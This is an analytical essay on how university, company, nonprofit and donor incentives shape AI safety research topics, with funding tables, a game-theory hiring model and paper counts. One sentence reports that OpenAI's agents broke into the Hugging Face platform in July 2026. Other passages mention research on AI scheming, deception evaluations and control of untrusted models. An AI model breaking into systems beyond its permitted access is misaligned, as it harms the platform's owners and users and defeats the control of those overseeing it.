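Some safety work needs a lot of engineering, but universities give little credit for it. The prospect of a company job can correct for this. A student who spends a year on a reliable tool for monitoring AI agents might have only one paper to show a hiring committee, while a company could value the tool itself. If that project is also the best one for safety, wanting to join a company improves the student's choice.

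The prospect of a company job can also discourage useful research that might embarrass the employer. A student might have to choose between improving a company's monitoring tools and investigating whether the company had kept its safety promises. Both projects might be useful, but the second would be awkward to discuss in a job interview there. Before joining Cambridge, Krueger wrote that technology companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy and were unlikely to support policies that threatened their core business. A student may anticipate this lack of support years before applying for a job.

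Celia Ford, writing in Hashim's Transformer newsletter *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), worries that established experts' incentives also shift as soon as they think they have a good chance of being hired by an AI company. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had recently left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had also gone to Google DeepMind. Ford compares them to regulators who take jobs in the industry they used to police. She grants that academics also have perverse incentives, and that company staff have so far been surprisingly open in criticising their employers.

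Pay is part of the attraction of a company job. Ford puts the median salaries of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. She thinks access may tempt people more than pay, because outsiders can't see the most advanced systems or the decisions about them. Access is probably at least as attractive to PhD students with four GPUs.

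The departures are only indirect evidence about students. The people Ford names are not machine learning researchers, and they had made their reputations before they moved. A list of people who left also doesn't show how many stayed or turned down offers. The departures could still affect students by showing that work on the economics or ethics of AI can lead to a well-paid job, and by removing supervisors who might have taught it.

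Some people would see a student's move to a company as the purpose of the PhD. A commenter on Krueger's earlier essay described a common view in language research that industry had produced nearly all the high-impact work of the previous three years. On that view, a safety-minded professor would achieve most by training students who then joined companies. Krueger suggested partnerships with companies and was more optimistic about small-scale experiments, which open-weight models have since made more realistic.

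### Hiring when papers are cheap

AI may make a student's papers a weaker sign of ability. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models how applicants and departments might respond. The model has applicants of high, medium and low potential. Those of high and medium potential choose between deep study, which gives them a real understanding of their field, and shallow study with AI, which is easier but doesn't give them that understanding. High-potential applicants write many papers either way, but medium-potential applicants do so only if they rely on AI. Low-potential applicants have few papers and no real understanding, whatever they do.

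A department sees whether an applicant has many papers or few, and whether they pass a test of understanding such as an interview. People who understand the field always pass. Others fail with probability *τ*, which measures how accurate the test is. If a job is worth *W* to a high-potential applicant and deep study costs them an extra *δ*, then deep study earns *W* − *δ*, while shallow study earns (1 − *τ*)*W*, the value of the job times the chance of passing by luck. When the department hires only people who pass, deep study is worthwhile if

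*τW* ≥ *δ*.

The department gains *A* if the person it hires has many papers, *B* if they understand the field, and *A* + *B* if both are true. If it hires nobody, it gets *r*. When *A* is at least *r*, having many papers is enough to justify hiring someone, so the department ignores the test and nobody studies deeply. This is the only stable outcome in that case, however accurate the test is.

When *A* is below *r*, the department needs to believe that an applicant understands the field, and up to four patterns can be stable. In Pal and Park's example, 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the test catches 90% of those who don't understand the field.

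| Who studies deeply | Whom departments hire | Hires who understand the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | – |
| High potential only | Applicants with many papers who pass | 86% |
| High and medium potential | Everyone who passes | 98% |
| Medium potential only | Applicants with few papers who pass | 96% |
| Nobody (*A* at least *r*) | Everyone with many papers | 0% |

The first pattern is a trap that exists no matter how much departments value understanding. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes must have been lucky, so departments hire nobody. An applicant who does study deeply looks the same as a lucky one and gains nothing from the effort. If only one department starts hiring applicants who pass, it gets only lucky ones. To escape the trap, several departments would have to change together and announce the change early enough for applicants to respond.

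In the fourth pattern, a long publication list counts against an applicant. Departments assume that anyone with many papers relied on AI, so they hire people with few papers who pass the test. High-potential applicants can't avoid this suspicion, because in this model they write many papers even when they study deeply.

Pal and Park then suppose that AI lets high-potential applicants write twice as many papers as before. Deep study now disappears among these applicants once *A* reaches half of *r*. For example, if *r* is 1 and *A* is 0.6, writing many papers was not enough alone to get a job before, but writing twice as many is worth 1.2, which is enough.

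Pal and Park used simulations to explore which pattern a real field would settle into. The simulations included 30 applicants of each kind and 30 departments, and both applicants and departments copied peers who did better. When the test caught only half of the applicants without understanding, high-potential applicants rarely studied deeply. When AI could also double applicants' output, neither kind studied deeply anywhere in the range tested. High-potential applicants studied deeply more often when departments could not hire on output alone. Departments therefore have reason to announce, before they receive implausibly long publication lists, that they won't hire on output alone.

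A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that hiring committees read at most three works per applicant and test candidates with blackboard talks. The preprint server arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. In the model, blackboard talks make the test more accurate, and limits on papers reduce how much departments value output. Reading only three works would also help a student who spends years on one difficult safety problem, because a rival's fourth paper would no longer count.

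The model fits mathematics and theory better than most AI safety research. It assumes that people who use AI learn nothing from using it, but a student who uses AI to write experimental code might have more time to think about the results. The model also leaves out the choice of research topic. An interview can show that a candidate understands a safety problem in depth without showing that the problem matters, so a department could escape the trap and still hire people who work on the wrong problems.

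### Dropping problems that AI may solve first

Mathematicians are already feeling some of this pressure. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students. Of the respondents, 69.9% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

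Some respondents described changes in what they worked on. One feared spending two months on a well-known conjecture only for an AI system to solve it in a single attempt, and said this had already discouraged them from at least two projects. Another worried about losing motivation for long-term work. A third now looked for their own unpublished problems but still feared that someone would give these problems to an AI system. A fourth said partial results had become impossible to publish because someone might quickly solve the whole problem.

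Brandenberger and colleagues describe their survey as an informal temperature check. They shared it through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. They printed about half of the written comments, chosen at random, and didn't count how many people had dropped a problem. Other respondents said AI had made them more productive or less daunted by unsolved problems. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have changed again.

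The fear of being overtaken discourages long projects most. Take projects A and B from the earlier example, which last 6 and 18 months, and suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that someone with an AI system publishes the answer first. The student then has a 74% chance of finishing project A before anyone else publishes, but only a 40% chance for project B. Without this risk, a student could expect nine times as many papers a year from A as from B, and the risk raises that ratio to almost 17.

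For AI safety, however, it matters why a student drops a problem. If an AI system is about to find a reliable way to detect deception in models, a student's own work on the problem would produce one only a few months sooner. *V* then falls along with *C*, and a student who wants a safer world is right to move to another problem. The student's agenda is distorted when they overestimate what AI will solve, or give up a problem that still needs human work because the credit has become too uncertain.

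Safety problems also differ in how easily people can check AI-generated answers. Software can verify a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for the claim that a model will behave well in untested situations. AI will probably take over the checkable problems first. One mathematician in the survey had already given up technical proofs to concentrate on concepts, but didn't know whether the change was good or bad. A safety student who did the same would be moving towards the work that is hardest to get accepted at machine learning conferences.

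## What independent research organisations reward instead

A researcher whose agenda doesn't suit academic conferences can pursue it at an independent research organisation, where staff aren't working towards a degree that depends on first-author papers. They answer to a director instead of a supervisor, and the director has to keep the donors' confidence.

### How three nonprofits choose their topics

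The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a single agenda. Its founder, Paul Christiano, recently came back to run it and explained why in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC wants to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to train safer models. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that a computer search can find the explanation without much more effort than it took to train the behaviour, and he gives that less than even odds.

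Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Including smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are rough personal estimates in a post that also advertises jobs at ARC, but he justifies the agenda entirely by its expected effect on safety, not by the papers it might produce.

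A 10% chance of success is half that of the invented project B, which was already almost too risky for a PhD student to try. But Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. On an older page, ARC said it planned to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out. The length of the project therefore depends on how the research is going rather than on a graduation date.

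People who join ARC accept its agenda. In a 2026 update, an ARC researcher wrote that the Matching Sampling Principle and similar ideas had produced many concrete technical problems in about 15 months. A newcomer presumably starts on one of those problems.

METR starts from the question of whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and changes its methods to suit. It used to concentrate on measuring what agents can do. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. For METR, success means that the public, governments and companies make better-informed decisions. In *Why donate?*, it cites the role of its research in forecasts of AI's effects and a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

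METR publishes mainly on its own website. Its work includes an external review of a risk report by Anthropic. The review would have little chance of acceptance at a machine learning conference because it contains no new method and concerns one company's document, but Anthropic and its critics can still use it.

FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave founded in 2022, runs several agendas at once. According to an older update, *What's New at FAR.AI*, it looked for projects that were too large for individual academics and didn't serve companies' interests. It tried out several and expanded the most promising. FAR.AI also publishes in peer-reviewed venues, so researchers who leave a university to work there can still publish at conferences.

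Junior scientists at FAR.AI have less freedom than senior researchers to choose their research agendas. In its job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI asks new scientists to take ownership of existing agendas and invites only senior researchers to pitch new ones. A junior scientist there is in much the same position as a PhD student funded by a professor's grant, but can leave without giving up a degree.

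FAR.AI has come to define success more by whether its work is adopted. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it aimed for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 and for frontier companies to adopt safety standards. A later self-description, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, makes getting safety methods used in practice the main goal. Adoption is a better sign of safety than publication, but rewarding it raises Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, because adoption is easier to measure than safety itself. A researcher who needs a company to adopt their results has reason to prefer a fix the company will accept over evidence that it should abandon a profitable product.

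### Training programmes and people working alone

Training programmes such as MATS compete with the PhD for the same beginners. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The programme's choice of mentors largely determines what newcomers can work on. Participants have months rather than years to impress someone who might hire or recommend them, so they have good reason to pick a well-defined problem that their mentor already cares about. A poor first idea also uses up a much larger share of their time than it would of a PhD student's.

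Researchers who have an idea and don't want a mentor can apply for a grant and work alone. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors. The fund is going through a transition, and payments may be late. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers decide what to fund, made 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025. The average grant, roughly $26,000, is well below one year's stipend on the Buterin fellowship.

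Independent researchers on grants can choose their topic more freely than almost anyone, but they may not have long to work on it. If each one-year grant has an 80% chance of renewal, the chance of getting the four renewals needed to last five years is 41% (0.8⁴). Many PhD students can count on funding for that long because they seldom lose their place. A grant-funded researcher may therefore have stronger reasons than a student to show quick results.

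### Dependence on a few donors

Nearly all of these organisations need donations, and one donor dominates. The table uses the bulletin's estimates of what donors gave to AI safety.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
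| Six others | about $30M | about $60M |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 56% in 2026. The bulletin's numbers are often best guesses. They include some money twice, when one donor gives through another, and omit many individuals and governments. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Using its own 2025 figure lowers its share only to about 69%.

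Dividing 1 by the sum of the donors' squared shares gives the number of equally large donors that would produce this concentration, about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026. If each donor has an independent 20% chance of liking an unusual agenda, the agenda has a 36% chance of finding support with two donors, 49% with three and 67% with five. Donors who talk to the same experts won't judge independently, so the benefit of having a few more is probably smaller.

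A single large donor can also fund ideas that a committee would reject. In the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, about 14 people scored each proposal, and novel proposals did badly. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, so one enthusiastic grantmaker can get an odd idea funded. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The risk is that one grantmaker's mistake can send a great deal of money and talent in the wrong direction.

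Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to bring it larger plans, and considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. *Project Tailwind* (2026) is its call for founders to start them. A founder recruited this way may sincerely share the donor's priorities, but the donor has influenced the agenda before any researcher joins, as a grant agency does when it pays for a PhD student's place.

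Some of this money also depends on the companies that the research is supposed to check. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that existing donors' wealth also relies heavily on AI, and notes that Anthropic had gone public by the time he published in November.

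Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are less directly exposed to AI share prices. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in late 2025, compared with roughly $21 billion in his fortune and their foundation combined. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and they own none of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed because it owns a large part of OpenAI. If AI shares crashed, organisations that had grown on AI wealth might have to drop long projects even if their donors still valued the research.

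Not every organisation depends on Coefficient Giving. METR lists more than a dozen sources of support, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI received money from Coefficient Giving, but also from Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Public money is growing too. The British government's Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of that money.

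### Renewals and access to companies

Large grants commonly last two or three years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Smaller grants can last as long. In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed two years of funding to FAR.AI's events and three years to its shared offices. An organisation with a three-year grant has about as much time as a British PhD student, although it needs results to show before the last year ends.

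Small organisations may have to justify their funding every year. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies how to prevent conflict involving powerful AI systems, summarised its activities for the year and asked for $400,000 towards the next year's budget in the same post. An idea that took three years to produce results would have given it little to report in the first two.

Donors can't examine every application closely. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) says that when he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he spent far more hours than it required but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Relying on such rules probably favours organisations with familiar founders and easily explained agendas. Hurried conference reviewers may also favour familiar work, but authors who get a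 hasty review can try another conference within months.

An organisation can protect its staff from some of this pressure. Its director can run a few safe projects alongside a risky one, as a supervisor can with several students, but the director can also keep paying the people whose project failed. Nobody on the risky project then needs a paper in their own name. This works better if the director trusts them, though a junior researcher who hopes to work elsewhere will still want work to show other employers.

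Frontier companies exert pressure without giving money. Barnes writes that METR has not taken payment from them for evaluations. METR also refuses donations from their employees. It does use free access and computing credits from the companies, and competing with them for staff makes its research expensive. METR did its earliest work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

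METR's position has improved since then, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its published pilot assessment of the risk of rogue AI agents. But a company that dislikes one report can still refuse to cooperate with the next. A METR researcher therefore has a reason to choose questions that companies will help answer, even without a financial conflict of interest. A PhD student who studies open-weight models doesn't need a company's permission, but can't examine how a company uses its unreleased models.

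### Forums and a small circle of peers

Independent researchers often publish first on LessWrong, an internet forum with many alignment readers, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They do this mainly because it's faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the mood of someone who expects human-level AI within two years and thinks there's no time to stand around writing papers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation, which a PhD student with a conference deadline would have found harder to take on at short notice.

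Forum discussions can be detailed and constructive, and their readers already understand why the problem matters. But Krueger wrote in 2022 that the forums had no established standards of rigour, so they worked like a poorly functioning social science. He had heard that trends, personality and celebrity had too much influence on which research people admired. A commenter suggested that such a system might reward new terminology, impressive but unhelpful mathematics and winning insiders' approval, among other things. The commenter also thought that people who believe AI could kill everyone would be less willing to publish something just to advance their careers.

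Admission to the Alignment Forum illustrates Krueger's concern. Its moderators don't consider a job in alignment enough for membership, and applicants must first win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Being known in the same circle also helps people get jobs. Alex Altair, who was hiring for an alignment team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers, while taking on someone he already knows is "just so much easier". So a newcomer with an unfashionable agenda has to impress people whose assumptions it may challenge.

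Transformer argues that this insularity leaves ideas without enough scrutiny and concentrates research in a few clusters. It cites researchers who study claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. They warn that a small group of authors who already fear such behaviour may read too much into their experiments, as scientists did in the 1970s when they thought apes had learned human language. The warning describes a possible source of error but doesn't show that the findings are false. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so at least one large donor has funded criticism of its own circle.

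Universities have cliques too, and fashion affects the whole of machine learning. Gleave told Transformer that researchers have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. If a researcher's standing depends on likes, a conference acceptance adds less to it, for PhD students as much as for nonprofit staff. But students usually still need reviewers who don't know them to accept some of their work. Nonprofit researchers can do without such reviewers, and according to Krueger, some of them said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

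Outside review can wait until an idea has developed. A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that a new idea can be rough at first, because its author mainly wants to know whether it's promising. Once there is a large literature and people are talking past each other, somebody needs to write down definitions or run experiments. On that view, an agenda can start on a forum but shouldn't stay there for years.

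### Whether donors made interpretability fashionable

Mechanistic interpretability is the usual example of an agenda that grew too popular. Hendrycks blames Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them for this. Some language researchers complain instead that newcomers ignore the established conferences and so keep reinventing existing methods.

The available grant count suggests that donors did not drive the surge in interpretability research. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes an analysis that found Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for interpretability and all other technical subjects.

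The count is inconclusive because $28 million is only a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and training that year. Donors could have increased interest in interpretability by funding training programmes whose mentors worked on it, even if they made few grants for interpretability itself. Listing those mentors' subjects year by year would help to test this. Comparing successful applicants with people who narrowly missed a place would be a better test, since it could show whether a programme changed anyone's topic or only admitted people who were already interested in interpretability.

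There is better evidence that beginners' demand for advisors influenced what academics study. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language had embraced mechanistic interpretability because so many people wanted advisors. Their explanation includes the line "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They know the field from the inside, but a joke doesn't show how many people changed subject. If they are right, a PhD student may end up with an agenda that donors and training programmes made popular, even if no donor pays the student.

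Interpretability also had advantages that didn't depend on donors. Students can do it with a few GPUs, and some critics suspect that companies like it because understanding a model better can also help them build more capable ones. If low computing needs were the main cause of the area's growth, students with little computing power should have moved into it fastest, whereas growth driven mainly by donors should have been strongest around the programmes they supported.

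Mechanistic interpretability may already be going out of fashion. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. In 2026, Christiano wrote that the large majority of alignment research fell into understanding how models generalise, preventing harmful behaviour and detecting misalignment, with ambitious mechanistic interpretability the largest exception. At least one independent organisation pays people to criticise this kind of work. FAR.AI's interpretability research includes finding faults with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand.

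### The exchange under *How to PhD*

*How to PhD*, written by an MIT student who works on catastrophic risks from biology, argues that a good researcher can often escape academic incentives altogether. It recommends asking an altruistic donor for money, finding collaborators and, if things go well, starting an organisation. Universities look "extremely misaligned", it says, compared with a donor who wants to solve the same problem. The author concedes that people who take this route will lack some of a university's resources, and suggests using a PhD to get whatever is missing, such as a research idea or a network of possible colleagues.

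Gleave, then a fourth-year PhD student at Berkeley, replied that incentives are misaligned everywhere. He had worked in quantitative finance, where success is easy to measure in money. One firm paid its trading groups according to their profits divided by the risk of their own strategies, so the groups swapped strategies with each other. This made each group look safer but left the firm no better off.

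Suppose two groups in a firm have equally profitable, equally risky strategies whose results are unrelated. If each gives half of its strategy to the other, each group's expected profit stays the same, but its risk (measured as the standard deviation) falls to 1/√2 of what it was. The ratio of profit to risk, which determines pay, rises by 41%, even though the firm still owns the same two strategies.

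Research is harder to measure than trading profit, so Gleave prefers weak incentives. It's hard to get fired from a PhD, and some supervisors give students a lot of freedom. To graduate, students have to persuade a few experts, whom they largely choose themselves, that their work deserves a degree. Gleave accepts that people who want academic jobs feel real pressure to publish, but thinks companies also press for impressive results, and donors press independent researchers for publications or other signs of progress.

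When asked whether this still held for a donor who shared the researcher's goal, Gleave drew partly on his experience assessing applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought such donors were much better than universities at picking important problems, and more willing to accept that a blog post or a private report might help more than a paper. However, he thought most of them were worse at judging whether someone had carried out the research well. He spent at most a tenth as much time on each applicant as a supervisor would, and usually saw only the final write-up. If the result was negative, he found it hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the researcher had tested it badly.

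This difficulty can discourage ambitious work even when the donor wants it. Suppose that half of all applicants are good researchers. A good researcher succeeds at a safe project 90% of the time and at a risky one 20% of the time, while a weak researcher succeeds at 50% and 5%. After a failed risky project, the chance that the researcher is good falls only from 50% to 46% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95)). But a donor with one grant to give will prefer a new applicant, who has a 50% chance of being good. Good researchers lose their funding 80% of the time if they choose the risky project, and 10% of the time if they choose the safe one.

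Now suppose someone watches the research closely and judges with 80% accuracy whether the researcher is good. When that person approves of a researcher whose risky project failed, the chance that the researcher is good rises to 77%, so renewing their funding makes sense. A good researcher who takes the risk then loses funding only about 16% of the time. Supervisors are well placed to make this judgement if they care about the project. So is the director of a research organisation, but Gleave points out that funding an organisation only passes the problem on to the director.

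*How to PhD* is right that a shared goal removes one cause of distortion. A donor who wants safer AI has no reason to prefer a publishable project to a more useful one, whereas a hiring committee often does. But the donor still has to judge who is making progress, and researchers will work towards whatever signs the donor uses. *How to PhD* was also written mainly with biology in mind, where publishing enough papers can take up more of a PhD than it does in machine learning.

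Gleave establishes from his own experience of making funding decisions that donors have a serious measurement problem. His evidence that a PhD's incentives are weak is more limited, since it comes largely from a student whose supervisor gave him unusual freedom. He later ran an organisation that existed partly to take on agendas too large for a single academic, so his defence of the PhD doesn't cover every kind of project. He observed that people funded by altruistic donors mostly try to play fair, but warned that this wouldn't last as the field grew. Coefficient Giving's spending has since grown about sixfold in two years, and some newcomers will care more about the money than the first grantees did.

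The table sets an ordinary PhD beside a typical post at an independent organisation, with people on individual grants included where they differ.

| | Universities | Independent organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topic | The student and supervisor, within the terms of any grant | The director and senior staff, under the influence of donors; people on individual grants propose their own |
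| Horizon | Three to seven years in all, divided into projects of a few months | Two or three years for a large grant, often a year or less for an individual |
| Test of success | Accepted papers, a thesis and, for academic jobs, a good reference | Use by companies and governments, and the opinion of donors and peers |
| Risk tolerated | Low until the student has enough papers, then potentially high | High where a donor trusts the director, low for someone who must soon apply again |
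| Typical failure | A sound paper on a problem that matters little | A whole group follows an idea that few outsiders have checked |

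## What the record shows about topics inside and outside universities

If universities and independent organisations reward different things, their researchers should work on different problems. Universities would publish many papers on attacks, benchmarks and interpretability in small models, and relatively few that test what a particular company's system can do. Several teams have counted safety papers in ways that partly test this prediction.

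### How many safety papers there are

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a machine learning model to identify them and deliberately defined safety very broadly. Output grew by 312% over the period but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles, and Carnegie Mellon ranked first for highly cited articles.

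The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A student who picks safety over another part of AI may lose nothing in citations, although a few highly cited papers can greatly raise an average.

Silva (2026) used a much narrower definition in *Whose Safety?*, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and adopts the definition companies use in order to criticise it. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences by title and abstract, and 2,182 were classified as safety research.

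| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

More than half of the safety papers in Silva's six-year count therefore appeared in 2025. The number of safety papers at these conferences grew from almost none when the 2020 cohort of PhD students started to more than a thousand a year when the 2025 cohort did.

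The totals depend heavily on definitions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) included more work on robustness and explanation, and found 2,874 papers purely about safety at twelve conferences, even without the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. Their method relies partly on keywords, so it also picks up changes in how authors describe their work, such as a student rewriting an abstract to mention safety if the topic becomes fashionable.

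### Universities and companies compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six American universities with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its share of the authors. Safety made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. This gap is weak evidence about safety students, because the universities' total includes papers by everyone there who studies language models for any reason.

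Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had come to depend on academics. The universities published 53 papers that mentioned misinformation or related problems such as phishing, and the companies published 8, although the universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives help explain such gaps, since a company has little reason to publicise harm that its own products cause. On these topics, universities appear to protect research that a company would discourage.

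Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI more closely in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They searched the companies' websites and the preprint server arXiv for research published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that fitted best. The table compares their results with the nearest categories in Silva's conference count.

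| Topic | Three companies, 2022–2024 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback, and overseeing advanced systems | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and attacks | 13% | 25% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 0% | 0.9% |
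| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.1% |

Interpretability and attacks make up a larger share of the conference papers, as we would expect from academic rewards. But the conferences also publish work by company staff, and the two teams defined their categories differently. If Silva's general evaluations of harm and trustworthiness counted as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the conference share for that category would rise from 0.5% to about 5%. The count also covers only main tracks, so it leaves out the separate NeurIPS track where many evaluations appear.

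Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't need the largest models and lends itself to publication. The paper counts can't separate the effect of limited access to the largest models from the effect of the incentive to publish.

Control research, which the nonprofit Redwood Research developed, is rare in both columns. The three companies had published nothing in this category by July 2024, although they had far more computing power than any university. Academic incentives therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the topic is rare at universities.

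Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics companies would continue to neglect. They considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected little growth in company research on models deliberately built to be misaligned, on the safety of interacting systems, or on safety by design, which tries to make systems safe from the outset, for instance with formal proofs. A student who picks one of these topics is less likely to duplicate a company's work, which makes the student's research more valuable for safety. Formal proofs are also publishable, so choosing a neglected topic may not hurt some students' careers.

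None of these counts separates nonprofits from universities and companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on papers from 35 laboratories, including METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, so its data might allow a comparison. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used a language model to classify AI preprint authors as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. The model's instructions group research institutes with universities and private organisations with companies, so a nonprofit laboratory could be classified as either academic or industry.

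### Output against experts' priorities

A difference in topics doesn't show which topics are better. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, including PhD students.

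Respondents rated an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance and tractability ratings, then ranked the 76 areas with enough responses. The table compares some of those ranks with the number of papers in Silva's nearest category.

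| Area in the survey | Rank of 76 | Conference papers in the nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 12 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 14 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 761, for all interpretability |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 2 |
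| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 60 | The same 761 |
| Robustness to small adversarial changes | 65 | 127 |

Some of the areas that experts rated highest barely appear at the conferences. This is the published evidence that most closely matches what critics of academic incentives predict. The evidence on interpretability is mixed, because experts rated testing and using its methods far above analyzing individual circuits. They also disagreed strongly about circuit analysis, so a student who works on it can find experts who approve.

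The ranks are fragile because most areas had few raters. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, had an importance score of 5 from three people and a tractability score of 4.25 from four. If one of the three had given it a 3 for importance, the product of its two scores would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.4 and its rank from first to sixth. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and the team told them to pick ones they knew, so they may have favoured their own specialities.

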